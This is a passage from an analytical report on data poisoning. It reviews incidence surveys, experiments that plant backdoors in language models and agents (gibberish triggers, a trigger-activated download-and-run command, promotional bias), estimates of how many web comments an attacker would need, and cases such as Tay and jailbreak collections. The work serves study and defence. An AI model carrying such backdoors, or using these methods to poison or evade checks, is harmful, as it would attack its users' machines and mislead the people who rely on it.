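| 52% | 50% | 0% | 26% |

The survey doesn't establish which of these rows is correct. The odd answers on other questions make the last two unlikely, because both assume that nobody ticked the box by mistake. Those answers don't help choose among the first three, where the true rate ranges from zero to one company in five.

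### Surveys of attempts, attacks and worries

Cisco's survey has a higher figure than IO's. In January and February 2025, Cisco surveyed 8,000 business leaders with security responsibilities at private companies in 30 markets, and 86% said their organisation had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past 12 months. Cisco lists "data poisoning attempts" at 38%, behind model theft or unauthorised access to a model (43%) and AI-assisted social engineering (42%). If the 38% is a share of only the companies that had an incident, it comes to 33% of all respondents.

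Cisco's survey counts attempts, which can include those a company's filters stopped and might include web pages with hidden instructions that no assistant ever read. Its figure should therefore be higher than IO's, although the two surveys share the same weaknesses. Cisco also sells security products. More than half of the companies it surveyed said they could not thoroughly assess the security of their AI, so it is hard to see how so many of them recognised a poisoning attempt.

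Between March and May 2025, the advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. In the previous 12 months, 29% had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, and 32% an attack through an application's prompt. Both figures could include some poisoning, since altering a document store is arguably an attack on infrastructure, and an instruction that ends up in an assistant's memory arrives through the prompt. But Gartner's announcement gives no separate figure for poisoning, and the attacks it counts need not have succeeded. Sampling error alone could also shift either figure by about five percentage points. Gartner advised companies to strengthen core controls and add targeted measures for each new risk "rather than making sweeping changes".

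The World Economic Forum's survey asked for opinions rather than incidents. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026) says the 804 respondents included academics and people from civil society as well as executives. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of them identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. This measures how worried well-informed people are, and they may all have read the same headlines. More usefully, the survey found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Because more companies are looking for problems, surveys may record more poisoning in the next few years even if attackers do nothing new.

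In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 34% of respondents named risks to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, among their top concerns with AI. Darktrace's *The Attack Surface* reports a much higher share, 61%, for the exposure of sensitive data. The 34% is the share of respondents who worry about such risks, but careless wording could easily turn it into the share of companies that have been poisoned.

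The subtitle of *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, begins "Poisoned Wells and Pure Springs", a metaphor for AI as a source of both attack and defence. Reviewers for *Data poisoning*, a guide from Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, found no figure for the incidence of poisoning in that survey. They also found none in Stanford's 2026 AI Index or in published research from Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and they note that the word "poison" never appears in the World Economic Forum's 64-page report.

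Nobody has measured the incidence of data poisoning well, but three surveys have some data on it. IO and Cisco asked companies about poisoning, and IBM's percentages can be used to calculate a rate among breached firms. Vectra AI concludes that nobody measures incidence. That is true of the sources its reviewers list, but they don't include these three surveys.

### What a sound study would need

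A study of incidence needs a random sample from a defined group of companies. National statistical offices already sample firms this way to ask whether they use AI, and they could add a few questions about security. Each company should give one answer, and the results should separate companies with a document store or a model of their own from those that only subscribe to a chatbot. Counting companies that have no document store, and so cannot suffer retrieval poisoning, makes the risk to the others look smaller.

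The questions should describe events instead of using the term "data poisoning." "Has your company experienced AI data poisoning?" leaves respondents to define the term themselves. It would be clearer to ask, "In the last 12 months, did anyone find a document that an outsider had placed in your AI assistant's files in order to change its answers?" The next questions would ask whether the answers did change and whether the company lost money, so that attempts, effects and harm are counted separately. Every question needs a "don't know" option. The wording has to stay the same from year to year, or any trend will be as hard to interpret as IO's figures on fines.

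Researchers also need to measure the errors instead of guessing at them. One easy method is to add an invented type of attack to the list. If 15% of respondents say they have experienced it, researchers have a rough estimate of how many people tick boxes at random. Another method, which takes more work, is to check a sample of the answers against evidence such as access logs and the planted files themselves.

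Suppose that 3,000 companies respond and 780 of them, 26%, say that they have suffered poisoning. Investigators visit 100 of the 780 and find good evidence at eight, which implies about 62 real cases among the 780. They also visit 200 of the 2,220 companies that said no and find three poisonings that the staff had missed, which implies about 33 more. The corrected estimate is about 96 companies, or 3.2%. The number of missed cases is the weakest part of this estimate because, with only three found in 200 visits, it could be anywhere from about seven to 96. A careful study would therefore have to spend most of its money on companies that said no.

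A cheaper way to estimate how many poisonings companies miss would be for researchers, with management's agreement, to add 20 harmless, marked test documents to a company's store and count how many the security team finds. If teams found four of the 20 on average, the number of real poisonings that companies report would need to be multiplied by five to estimate the true number. The test documents would have to be as well hidden as an attacker's, which is difficult to arrange when so few real examples are available to copy.

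Sample size is the easiest part of such a study to get right. Measuring a true rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 companies, about as many as responded to IO's survey. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample that size would contain about three poisoned companies, too few to show much about how the attacks happen or which companies are most at risk.

Even a perfect survey of customers would miss poisoning in a base model's training data, because only the developer can examine that data, and none of these surveys asked developers. Researchers have instead studied this kind of poisoning by poisoning their own models and counting how many planted documents it took.

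## How much planted text it takes to poison a language model

In 2025, researchers used 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in language models, and that number was enough for both a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. But the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and the planted behaviour was printing gibberish. Two 2026 studies tested whether a stranger's text could get into a training set and whether poison could make a model do something more dangerous.

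### The same 250 documents at every size

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that the smallest share of poisoned training tokens that still made a finished model produce gibberish was 0.001%. That would be 2.6 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and 110 million for the 11-trillion-token model cited by NIST. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the required percentage is fixed, an attacker has to plant more text to poison them.

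Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training text. The team was from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that researchers consider efficient. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. Training runs vary by chance, so they ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

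Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

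perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th one. If every token had a 1-in-20 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly easy to guess from the words before it, while random tokens score in the hundreds. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that made the text visibly worse.

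With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny and shrinking part of the whole:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
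| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the charts Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the smallest model was affected least, although its training data had 22 times the concentration of poison in the largest model's. Its perplexity rose by about 240, against 400 to 500 for the two largest models. If the share of poisoned text mattered most, the smallest model should have been affected most.

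In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But when they packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of texts a model processes in a single training step, the model needed more of them. This may be because the poison has to appear in several separate steps.

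One likely reason the number stays constant is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another may be that the trigger appeared nowhere else, so nothing in the billions of clean tokens contradicted what the model learned from the planted text. If so, the finding may not extend to planted claims that other text disputes, such as that one manufacturer's seals are the best.

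It also doesn't extend to poison that has no trigger and simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the fractional rise Δ in the model's perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, so the damage does depend on the share. They proved that under smooth textbook assumptions *a* would equal 2, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would cut the damage ten-thousandfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the stage of training, so the damage in a small model is a poor guide to the damage in a large one.

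Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and that more complicated ones may take more poison. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant flaws in code or get a model to ignore its safety training. Gibberish is of limited use to an attacker, because a buyer would notice at once if the pump maker's assistant answered in random syllables.

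### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and corrupting one can take few examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model misjudge whether texts containing a chosen phrase were positive or negative, and a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable in most of the model families tested, though the trend was reversed in Google's Gemma-2 family.

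Neither study tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data, so Souly and colleagues did this for fine-tuning too. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it to comply whenever three invented Latin-sounding words followed the request. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. The rest of the data was harmless questions and answers.

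Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the result. The researchers fitted a formula to their measurements, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when the dataset has 1,000 examples and about 34 when it has 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than the small difference between them.

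They ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Making the model switch to German after the trigger in more than 80% of cases took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. Raising it to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

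The pump maker fine-tuned its model on 4,000 old purchase requests, so 90 poisoned ones would be about 2% of the file. One person could write that many by hand. Ordinary tests would not reveal them. On 100 school science questions, one poisoned Llama model got 75% right and a model fine-tuned on clean data got 50%, both down from 95% before fine-tuning.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

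A poisoned model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the last. Backdoors planted early in fine-tuning disappeared almost completely after 100,000 clean examples.

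The researchers also imitated alignment, the stage in which developers train a model to behave as they want. Answering in German stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia.

This test favours the defender, because the new examples trained the model to do the opposite of what the poison had trained it to do. Real safety training does the same for harmful requests by training models to refuse them. But developers don't have training examples to counter a preference for one firm's seals, or a habit of producing nonsense after a particular word. This fits the 2024 experiments, where backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly disappeared during alignment, as Souly and colleagues note, while the gibberish survived.

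In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in two stages, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. The first stage had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals. When they poisoned 90 of the refusals (2%), the models obeyed harmful requests containing the trigger more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then cut this to nearly zero.

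But the backdoor was only dormant. After poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, the researchers could raise the attack's success rate close to 100% by also reversing up to 1% of the preference pairs. In a different kind of preference training, which uses a separate model to score answers, corrupting 5% of the pairs did almost nothing alone but worked when combined with the earlier poison. Testing either dataset alone can therefore make an attack look harmless even if it works when both are poisoned. The attacker needs access to both datasets, though, which is harder to get than access to one.

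### From a web comment to a training set

All of these researchers added the poisoned text to the training data themselves. According to Anthropic, an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting text into that data, and the number of documents matters less. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could just make that page longer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in the comment sections of other people's websites would get into training data. An attacker would need only software that fills in forms. The study used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training sets, and divided the process into three stages.

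1. **Can the attacker post on the page?** They scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. **Does the comment survive extraction?** Developers use software to pull the readable text out of a web page and discard menus and other clutter. The researchers replaced real comments in their copies of the pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% came through.
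3. **Does the page pass the filters?** They used the filters from Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and a quality filter 47.1% of what remained. Multiplied together, these come to 5.5%.

The probability that planted text ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

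0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The figure is for pages chosen at random, 96.6% of which have no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need far fewer comments, a modest number for anyone who already runs a spam operation: about 6,300, or 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055).

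Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites because that could have harmed the sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators who delete comments. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only 23% accepted comments from people without an account. The attacker also has to guess which pages a crawler will visit, and the comment has to be there when it does. Developers of commercial models may also filter their training data more strictly than Dolma 3 was filtered.

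The comments are also much shorter than Souly's poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, it would take about 8,400 comments in the final dataset to match 250 documents, and the attacker would have to post about 210,000. Nobody has tested whether the number needed in the dataset is closer to 250 or 8,400.

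Filters judge whole pages, so they gave little protection against planted text specifically. They passed 7.2% of the real comments and 5.5% of the planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Having a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds didn't help the attacker much.

Advertising networks also place outsiders' content on thousands of sites, but this route fails. The researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a real browser, most adverts sat in sealed frames, separate from the page's own text. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms.

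Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to do this to pages containing different kinds of poison.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger (trigger intact) | 6.7% |
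| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

The attack that needs only 250 documents is therefore among the easiest to remove by rewriting. A plain sentence of praise usually survives because it looks like any other opinion, so rewriting would be poor protection against a dishonest seal manufacturer advertising itself through the base model.

Graf and colleagues tested whether such praise works by pretraining models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data that favoured one company over its rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

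| | Smallest model, clean | Smallest model, poisoned | Largest model, clean | Largest model, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 55.3% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 56.5% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in these runs. Instruction tuning, a round of fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers, used no poisoned data and weakened the effect at every model size. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 2.7-point gap that remained in the largest model could easily be chance, because the test used 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies.

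At 0.001% of tokens, the 1.3-billion-weight model still moved from 52.5% to 63.7% after pretraining. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that share amounts to some 10,000 comments in the final dataset. To get that many included, an attacker would have to post roughly 260,000. Only about two points of bias remained after instruction tuning, so a manufacturer would do better to buy advertising.

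### Poisoning a model that acts as an agent

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they run commands. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison in the pretraining text alone could make an agent attack its user's computer. Several of the researchers were from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent by training it on clean data in three rounds: example conversations, preferences about safe answers, and automatically marked command-line tasks.

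The poisoned text trained the model to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, and so change what runs on the victim's machine without poisoning the model again.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", standing in for the name of a targeted company. The company's employees would type such paths every day, so the attacker would not have to place the trigger anywhere. An attacker targeting the pump maker could in principle use the name of its shared drive.

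The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which a user mentions the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others, which they call declarations, stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update saying that files at a certain path require the command. A language model wrote about 500,000 declarations, covering 10,000 topics in 50 styles each.

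The declarations worked far better. The results below are for finished agents, and a request counts as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Agent size (weights) | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation conversations, the attack's success rate on the largest agent was only 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare characters. Hu and colleagues think that later training overwrites the replies an agent learns from conversations, while declarations teach it beliefs that it applies in new situations. Clean training did little to remove those beliefs. With the file path, the success rate on the 4-billion-weight agent was 92.0% after the first round and 92.7% after the last.

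Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who needs one success among many users, but it overstates the risk of a single request. On a single try, the largest agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare characters. If that 1.8% applied equally to every request, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The measured rate was 10.5%, so the backdoor must fire repeatedly on a few requests and never on most of them. A security team could try the trigger on several dozen requests and see nothing.

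Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks. Models trained on clean data never produced the command. Results varied a lot between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized agent with the file path.

The bigger qualification is that 250 documents, the number that had produced gibberish at every model size, never made the finished agents run the command at any size tested. With 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent ran it on 1.4% of requests with the rare characters. These documents were shorter than Souly's, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than Souly's 250. The difference in results is therefore probably due to the harder behaviour and the clean training that followed, not just to a smaller amount of poison.

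Graf's survival rates give a rough idea of what each dose would cost an attacker who relied on web comments:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents needed | Comments to post | Pages to try at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Harmful command on 1.4% of requests, rare characters | 2,500 | 63,000 | 1.9 million |
| Harmful command on 93% of requests, company name | 500,000 | 12.6 million | 370 million |

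The first row assumes that filters would treat gibberish like a normal comment, which favors the attacker. Website owners and Common Crawl's users would probably notice a campaign as large as the one in the last row, though an attacker could also set up its own websites and avoid the comment forms. A dose somewhere between the last two rows might be enough. With 50,000 documents and the rare characters, the middle-sized agent ran the command on 20.8% of requests, but the smaller and larger agents did so on less than 1%. Each of those results comes from a single training run.

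Hu and Graf also reached different results on model size. Hu found that larger agents were more dangerous, while Graf found that larger models lost more of the poison. But they tested different kinds of poison. Graf's gave a general opinion, which ordinary conversations about aircraft or cars may dilute, while Hu's tied a specific action to a specific cue that never appeared in clean training. Graf's largest model was also smaller than two of Hu's three. Neither study alone shows that scale protects a model or endangers it.

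### Buying a model and fine-tuning one

A company that buys access to a model can't find a backdoor with ordinary tests, because a poisoned model does as well on them as a clean one, so it has to rely on its supplier's filters and later training. On the evidence so far, an outsider could plausibly plant a crude backdoor in pretraining data, but one that survives alignment and is useful to the attacker takes far more text or a more direct way to get text into the training data. The pump maker's risk from poisoned pretraining data is probably small.

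The company can control what the model is able to do. Hu and colleagues recommend watching an agent's actions, because any backdoor of this kind has to end in a command. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only listed commands and ask a person to approve risky ones. If the pump maker's assistant can only answer questions and draft orders, it cannot run a planted download command.

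The numbers are less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes its own model. In most of the experiments, 20 to 100 poisoned examples were enough, and they don't have to pass through a crawler or filter to reach the model. The attacker does still need a way to get them into the fine-tuning file.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 invented alerts to sort security alerts into harmless and malicious. They then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The models still sorted 82.7% of the general test alerts correctly, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, so a company comparing only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

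The example has weaknesses. A Llama model fine-tuned on clean data scored 96%, so anyone who had a clean version to compare would have noticed a problem. A clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts, which makes the poisoned version's 100% less impressive. The alerts were also far simpler than real ones.

Still, the pump maker's purchase requests would be open to the same trick, with a supplier's name in place of Alice's. Unlike the developer of a base model, the company can have somebody read all 4,000 examples. A reviewer would find this kind of poison in an afternoon by sorting the examples by supplier and looking for a firm whose quotes the buyers supposedly always accepted. A trigger made of an odd phrase would be harder to spot.

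### What nobody has tested at full scale

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights. The 520-billion-weight model that NIST cites is 40 times larger and was trained on 42 times as much text. In a dataset that size, 250 of Souly's documents would make up 0.000004% of the tokens. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds as models grow.

Whether poisoning takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data matters more for attacks that make agents run harmful commands than for attacks that make models produce gibberish. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 500,000 poisoned documents would be enough to plant a harmful command if the required number is fixed, but the attacker would need 55 million if the required share is fixed at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues could not settle this because their runs with smaller doses were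 too few and too erratic. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, which is reasonable but extrapolates from three model sizes.

Commercial training also has steps that these experiments left out or simplified. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether poison would survive it. No one outside the large companies can test their filters on planted comments. The planted behaviours were also all fixed responses, such as nonsense, another language or one particular command. A backdoor that made a model add a subtly different flaw to each program it edits would be more useful to an attacker and harder to catch, and nobody has shown how many documents that would take.

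Developers could answer some of these questions by planting harmless marked text on the web and checking whether their own models learn it, but none of the studies here had a developer's access to the models. The remaining evidence about real training sets comes from cases where someone tampered with one.

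## Recorded cases of poisoned training data

Only a few public cases involve someone corrupting the training data of a system already in service. The best documented are spammers' attempts to poison Gmail's filter in 2017 and 2018 and the corruption of a Microsoft chatbot in 2016. Both systems learned directly from their users. Two reports from 2025 concern modern chatbots, but neither shows that training data caused the behaviour it describes.

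### Systems that learn from their users

When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", the report can become a training example for the filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly exploited this by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google, where Bursztein worked on defences against abuse, saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Google can see which accounts send the reports, so this is strong evidence of attempts, but Bursztein doesn't say that any of them got more spam into people's inboxes.

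A spam filter like this is much easier to poison than a base model. Anyone with an e-mail account can add a labelled example with one click, without relying on a crawler or getting past a developer's filters. The spam filter only decides whether a message is spam, so every false report pushes it in the direction the spammer wants. It also has to keep learning because spam keeps changing, and spammers can check their progress by e-mailing their own accounts. Someone who plants text for a base model has to wait until the developer trains a new one.

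The filter is also easier to defend, because each report comes from an account. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute. Suppose a filter trains each week on 1 million honest "not spam" reports, and a spammer with 200 accounts submits 5,000 false ones from each. Half of the reports are then false. If the filter accepts at most ten per account, only 2,000 false reports get through, or 0.2% of the total, and the spammer would need 100,000 accounts to make half the reports false again. Bursztein notes that underground forums routinely sell accounts. The limit therefore makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

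Another option is to give less weight to each further report from the same account. If each counts half as much as the one before, an account's total influence never exceeds that of two reports, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Bursztein also advises running a new filter alongside the old one to see how much their results differ, and keeping a fixed set of messages that the new filter must sort correctly before launch. The developer of a base model can make similar comparisons but often can't tell who wrote a web page, so it is harder to limit what one person contributes.

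Bursztein also counts the reverse tactic, reporting legitimate content as abusive, as poisoning. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's stores. A rival could similarly report the pump maker's e-mails as spam, so a company can be harmed by the poisoning of a system it does not own.

4chan users were also behind the best-known poisoning case, that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public registry of attacks on AI maintained by an American non-profit, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group sent it racist and offensive messages. Tay began to produce similar language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours and apologised. Some of the offensive output came from a "repeat after me" function that made Tay echo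 whatever a user typed. But MITRE reports that Tay also used such language unprompted with innocent users, which suggests that it had learned to do so. Microsoft lost a product, so this case includes an attempt, an effect and a harm, though MITRE gives no figure for the cost.

MITRE's other example dates from 2020, when the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a tool to make many altered copies of one malicious file and uploaded them within a short time to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. The copies had identical compile times, and their code was 74% to 98% alike. Several security companies began classifying the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies would not run.

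MITRE concludes that the copies poisoned the data that detection software learns from, but it gives no example of a detector that then missed a real attack or blocked a legitimate program. It lists the culprit as unknown, and without a known motive it is hard to say whether the poisoning was intentional.

### Two chatbots and a collection of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is text that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. By early 2025, a jailbreak writer known as Pliny the Liberator had posted a collection on the code-sharing site GitHub that covered more than 25 models. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) argues that this collection ended up in the training data of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and calls this a real-world case of data poisoning. In late January 2025, without searching the web, R1 dropped its safety rules after a short request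 that referred to Pliny's work.

Their argument is that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training because it couldn't have looked them up. This leaves out the possibility that R1 was simply easy to persuade. The request made it fairly plain what the user wanted, and a model with weak safety training might have gone along with it whatever it had read. Three tests, each repeated many times, would help to separate the explanations:

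| Possible cause | Search on, real name | Search off, real name | Search off, invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the training data | Works | Works | Fails |
| Jailbreaks found by live search | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A model that is easy to persuade | Works | Works | Works |

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report a success with search off, which rules out live search, but no test with an invented name. Even if an invented name had failed, R1 might have learned who Pliny was from news articles and complied without having been trained on a jailbreak. Settling the question would require searching R1's training data or retraining the model without the collection, which only DeepSeek can do.

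They also cite a July 2024 prediction that malicious text would take about six months to show up in new models. The R1 discovery came six months later, but the prediction would have fitted almost any model released that winter.

It is also unclear whether anyone intended to poison R1. Pliny published the collection openly, where people could read and use it. If that was the only purpose, and DeepSeek collected the page along with the rest of the web, R1 learned from harmful text that nobody had planted. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not say that Pliny posted the jailbreaks to get them into a training set. Their article appeared on the website of 0DIN, which sells security services for generative AI and so benefits from interest in the threat.

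Later accounts are more certain and give different details. Lakera, which also sells AI-security software, says hidden prompts in code comments gave DeepSeek's model a backdoor. The original article describes a public collection of jailbreaks and mentions hidden text only as something an attacker might use.

Lakera also reports the second case, which involves Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. Typing one short term associated with Pliny apparently removed the model's restrictions. Lakera says the "likely cause" is that Grok's training data was full of jailbreaks posted on the social network X. Its source for the case is a post on X. Grok can search X while it answers, and Lakera mentions no test with search turned off, so any of the three explanations in the table could be right.

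Live search is a serious possibility because it explains a similar case that Lakera describes. Pliny had seeded text across the web, and an 11-word request then got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to write explicit rap lyrics after its search tool retrieved that text. A user can't tell this apart from poisoned training data, but blocking the web pages would fix Qwen, while a model that had learned the behaviour would need more training.

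Neither account identifies a company that lost anything. Jailbreaks also work on models that nobody has poisoned, so even a proven case might add little to the risk for a company whose customers can talk to its chatbot. The poisoning would matter more if the same words worked when the model read them in a document, because a supplier could then put them in a quote to the pump maker. Neither account includes a test of this.

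### Poisoning as protest

Some artists who object to AI companies training on their work alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade before posting them. The changes are almost invisible to people, but they can make a picture of a dog look like a cat to the model. A model that trains on enough of these pictures captioned "dog" starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. Vectra AI notes that fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control how the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL responded to a chosen prompt.

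The researchers added the poison to the training data themselves, as in the experiment that planted gibberish with 250 documents. An artist has to hope that a developer collects the pictures, keeps them and doesn't process them in a way that removes the changes. Vectra AI cites a 2024 study that found related tools "only provide a false sense of security", because enlarging the pictures with off-the-shelf software weakened the protection. Those tools are meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style and don't poison anything, so the study doesn't show that enlarging pictures would defeat Nightshade.

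TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a similar protest that uses text. Some supporters want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated content, and others discuss uploading corrupted information for future models to learn. They hope to make chatbots too unreliable to trust, which might discourage companies from scraping creative work.

The amount of text needed is a serious obstacle. Halder and colleagues found that the damage from poison without a trigger depends on its share of the training text. To reach even 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token training set, protesters would need 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. If only 5.5% got through the filters, as in Graf's study, they would have to publish 200 million pages. Software could write that many, but developers would probably notice a campaign of that size. A planted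 trigger would take far fewer documents, but it would affect only the ChatGPT users who typed it.

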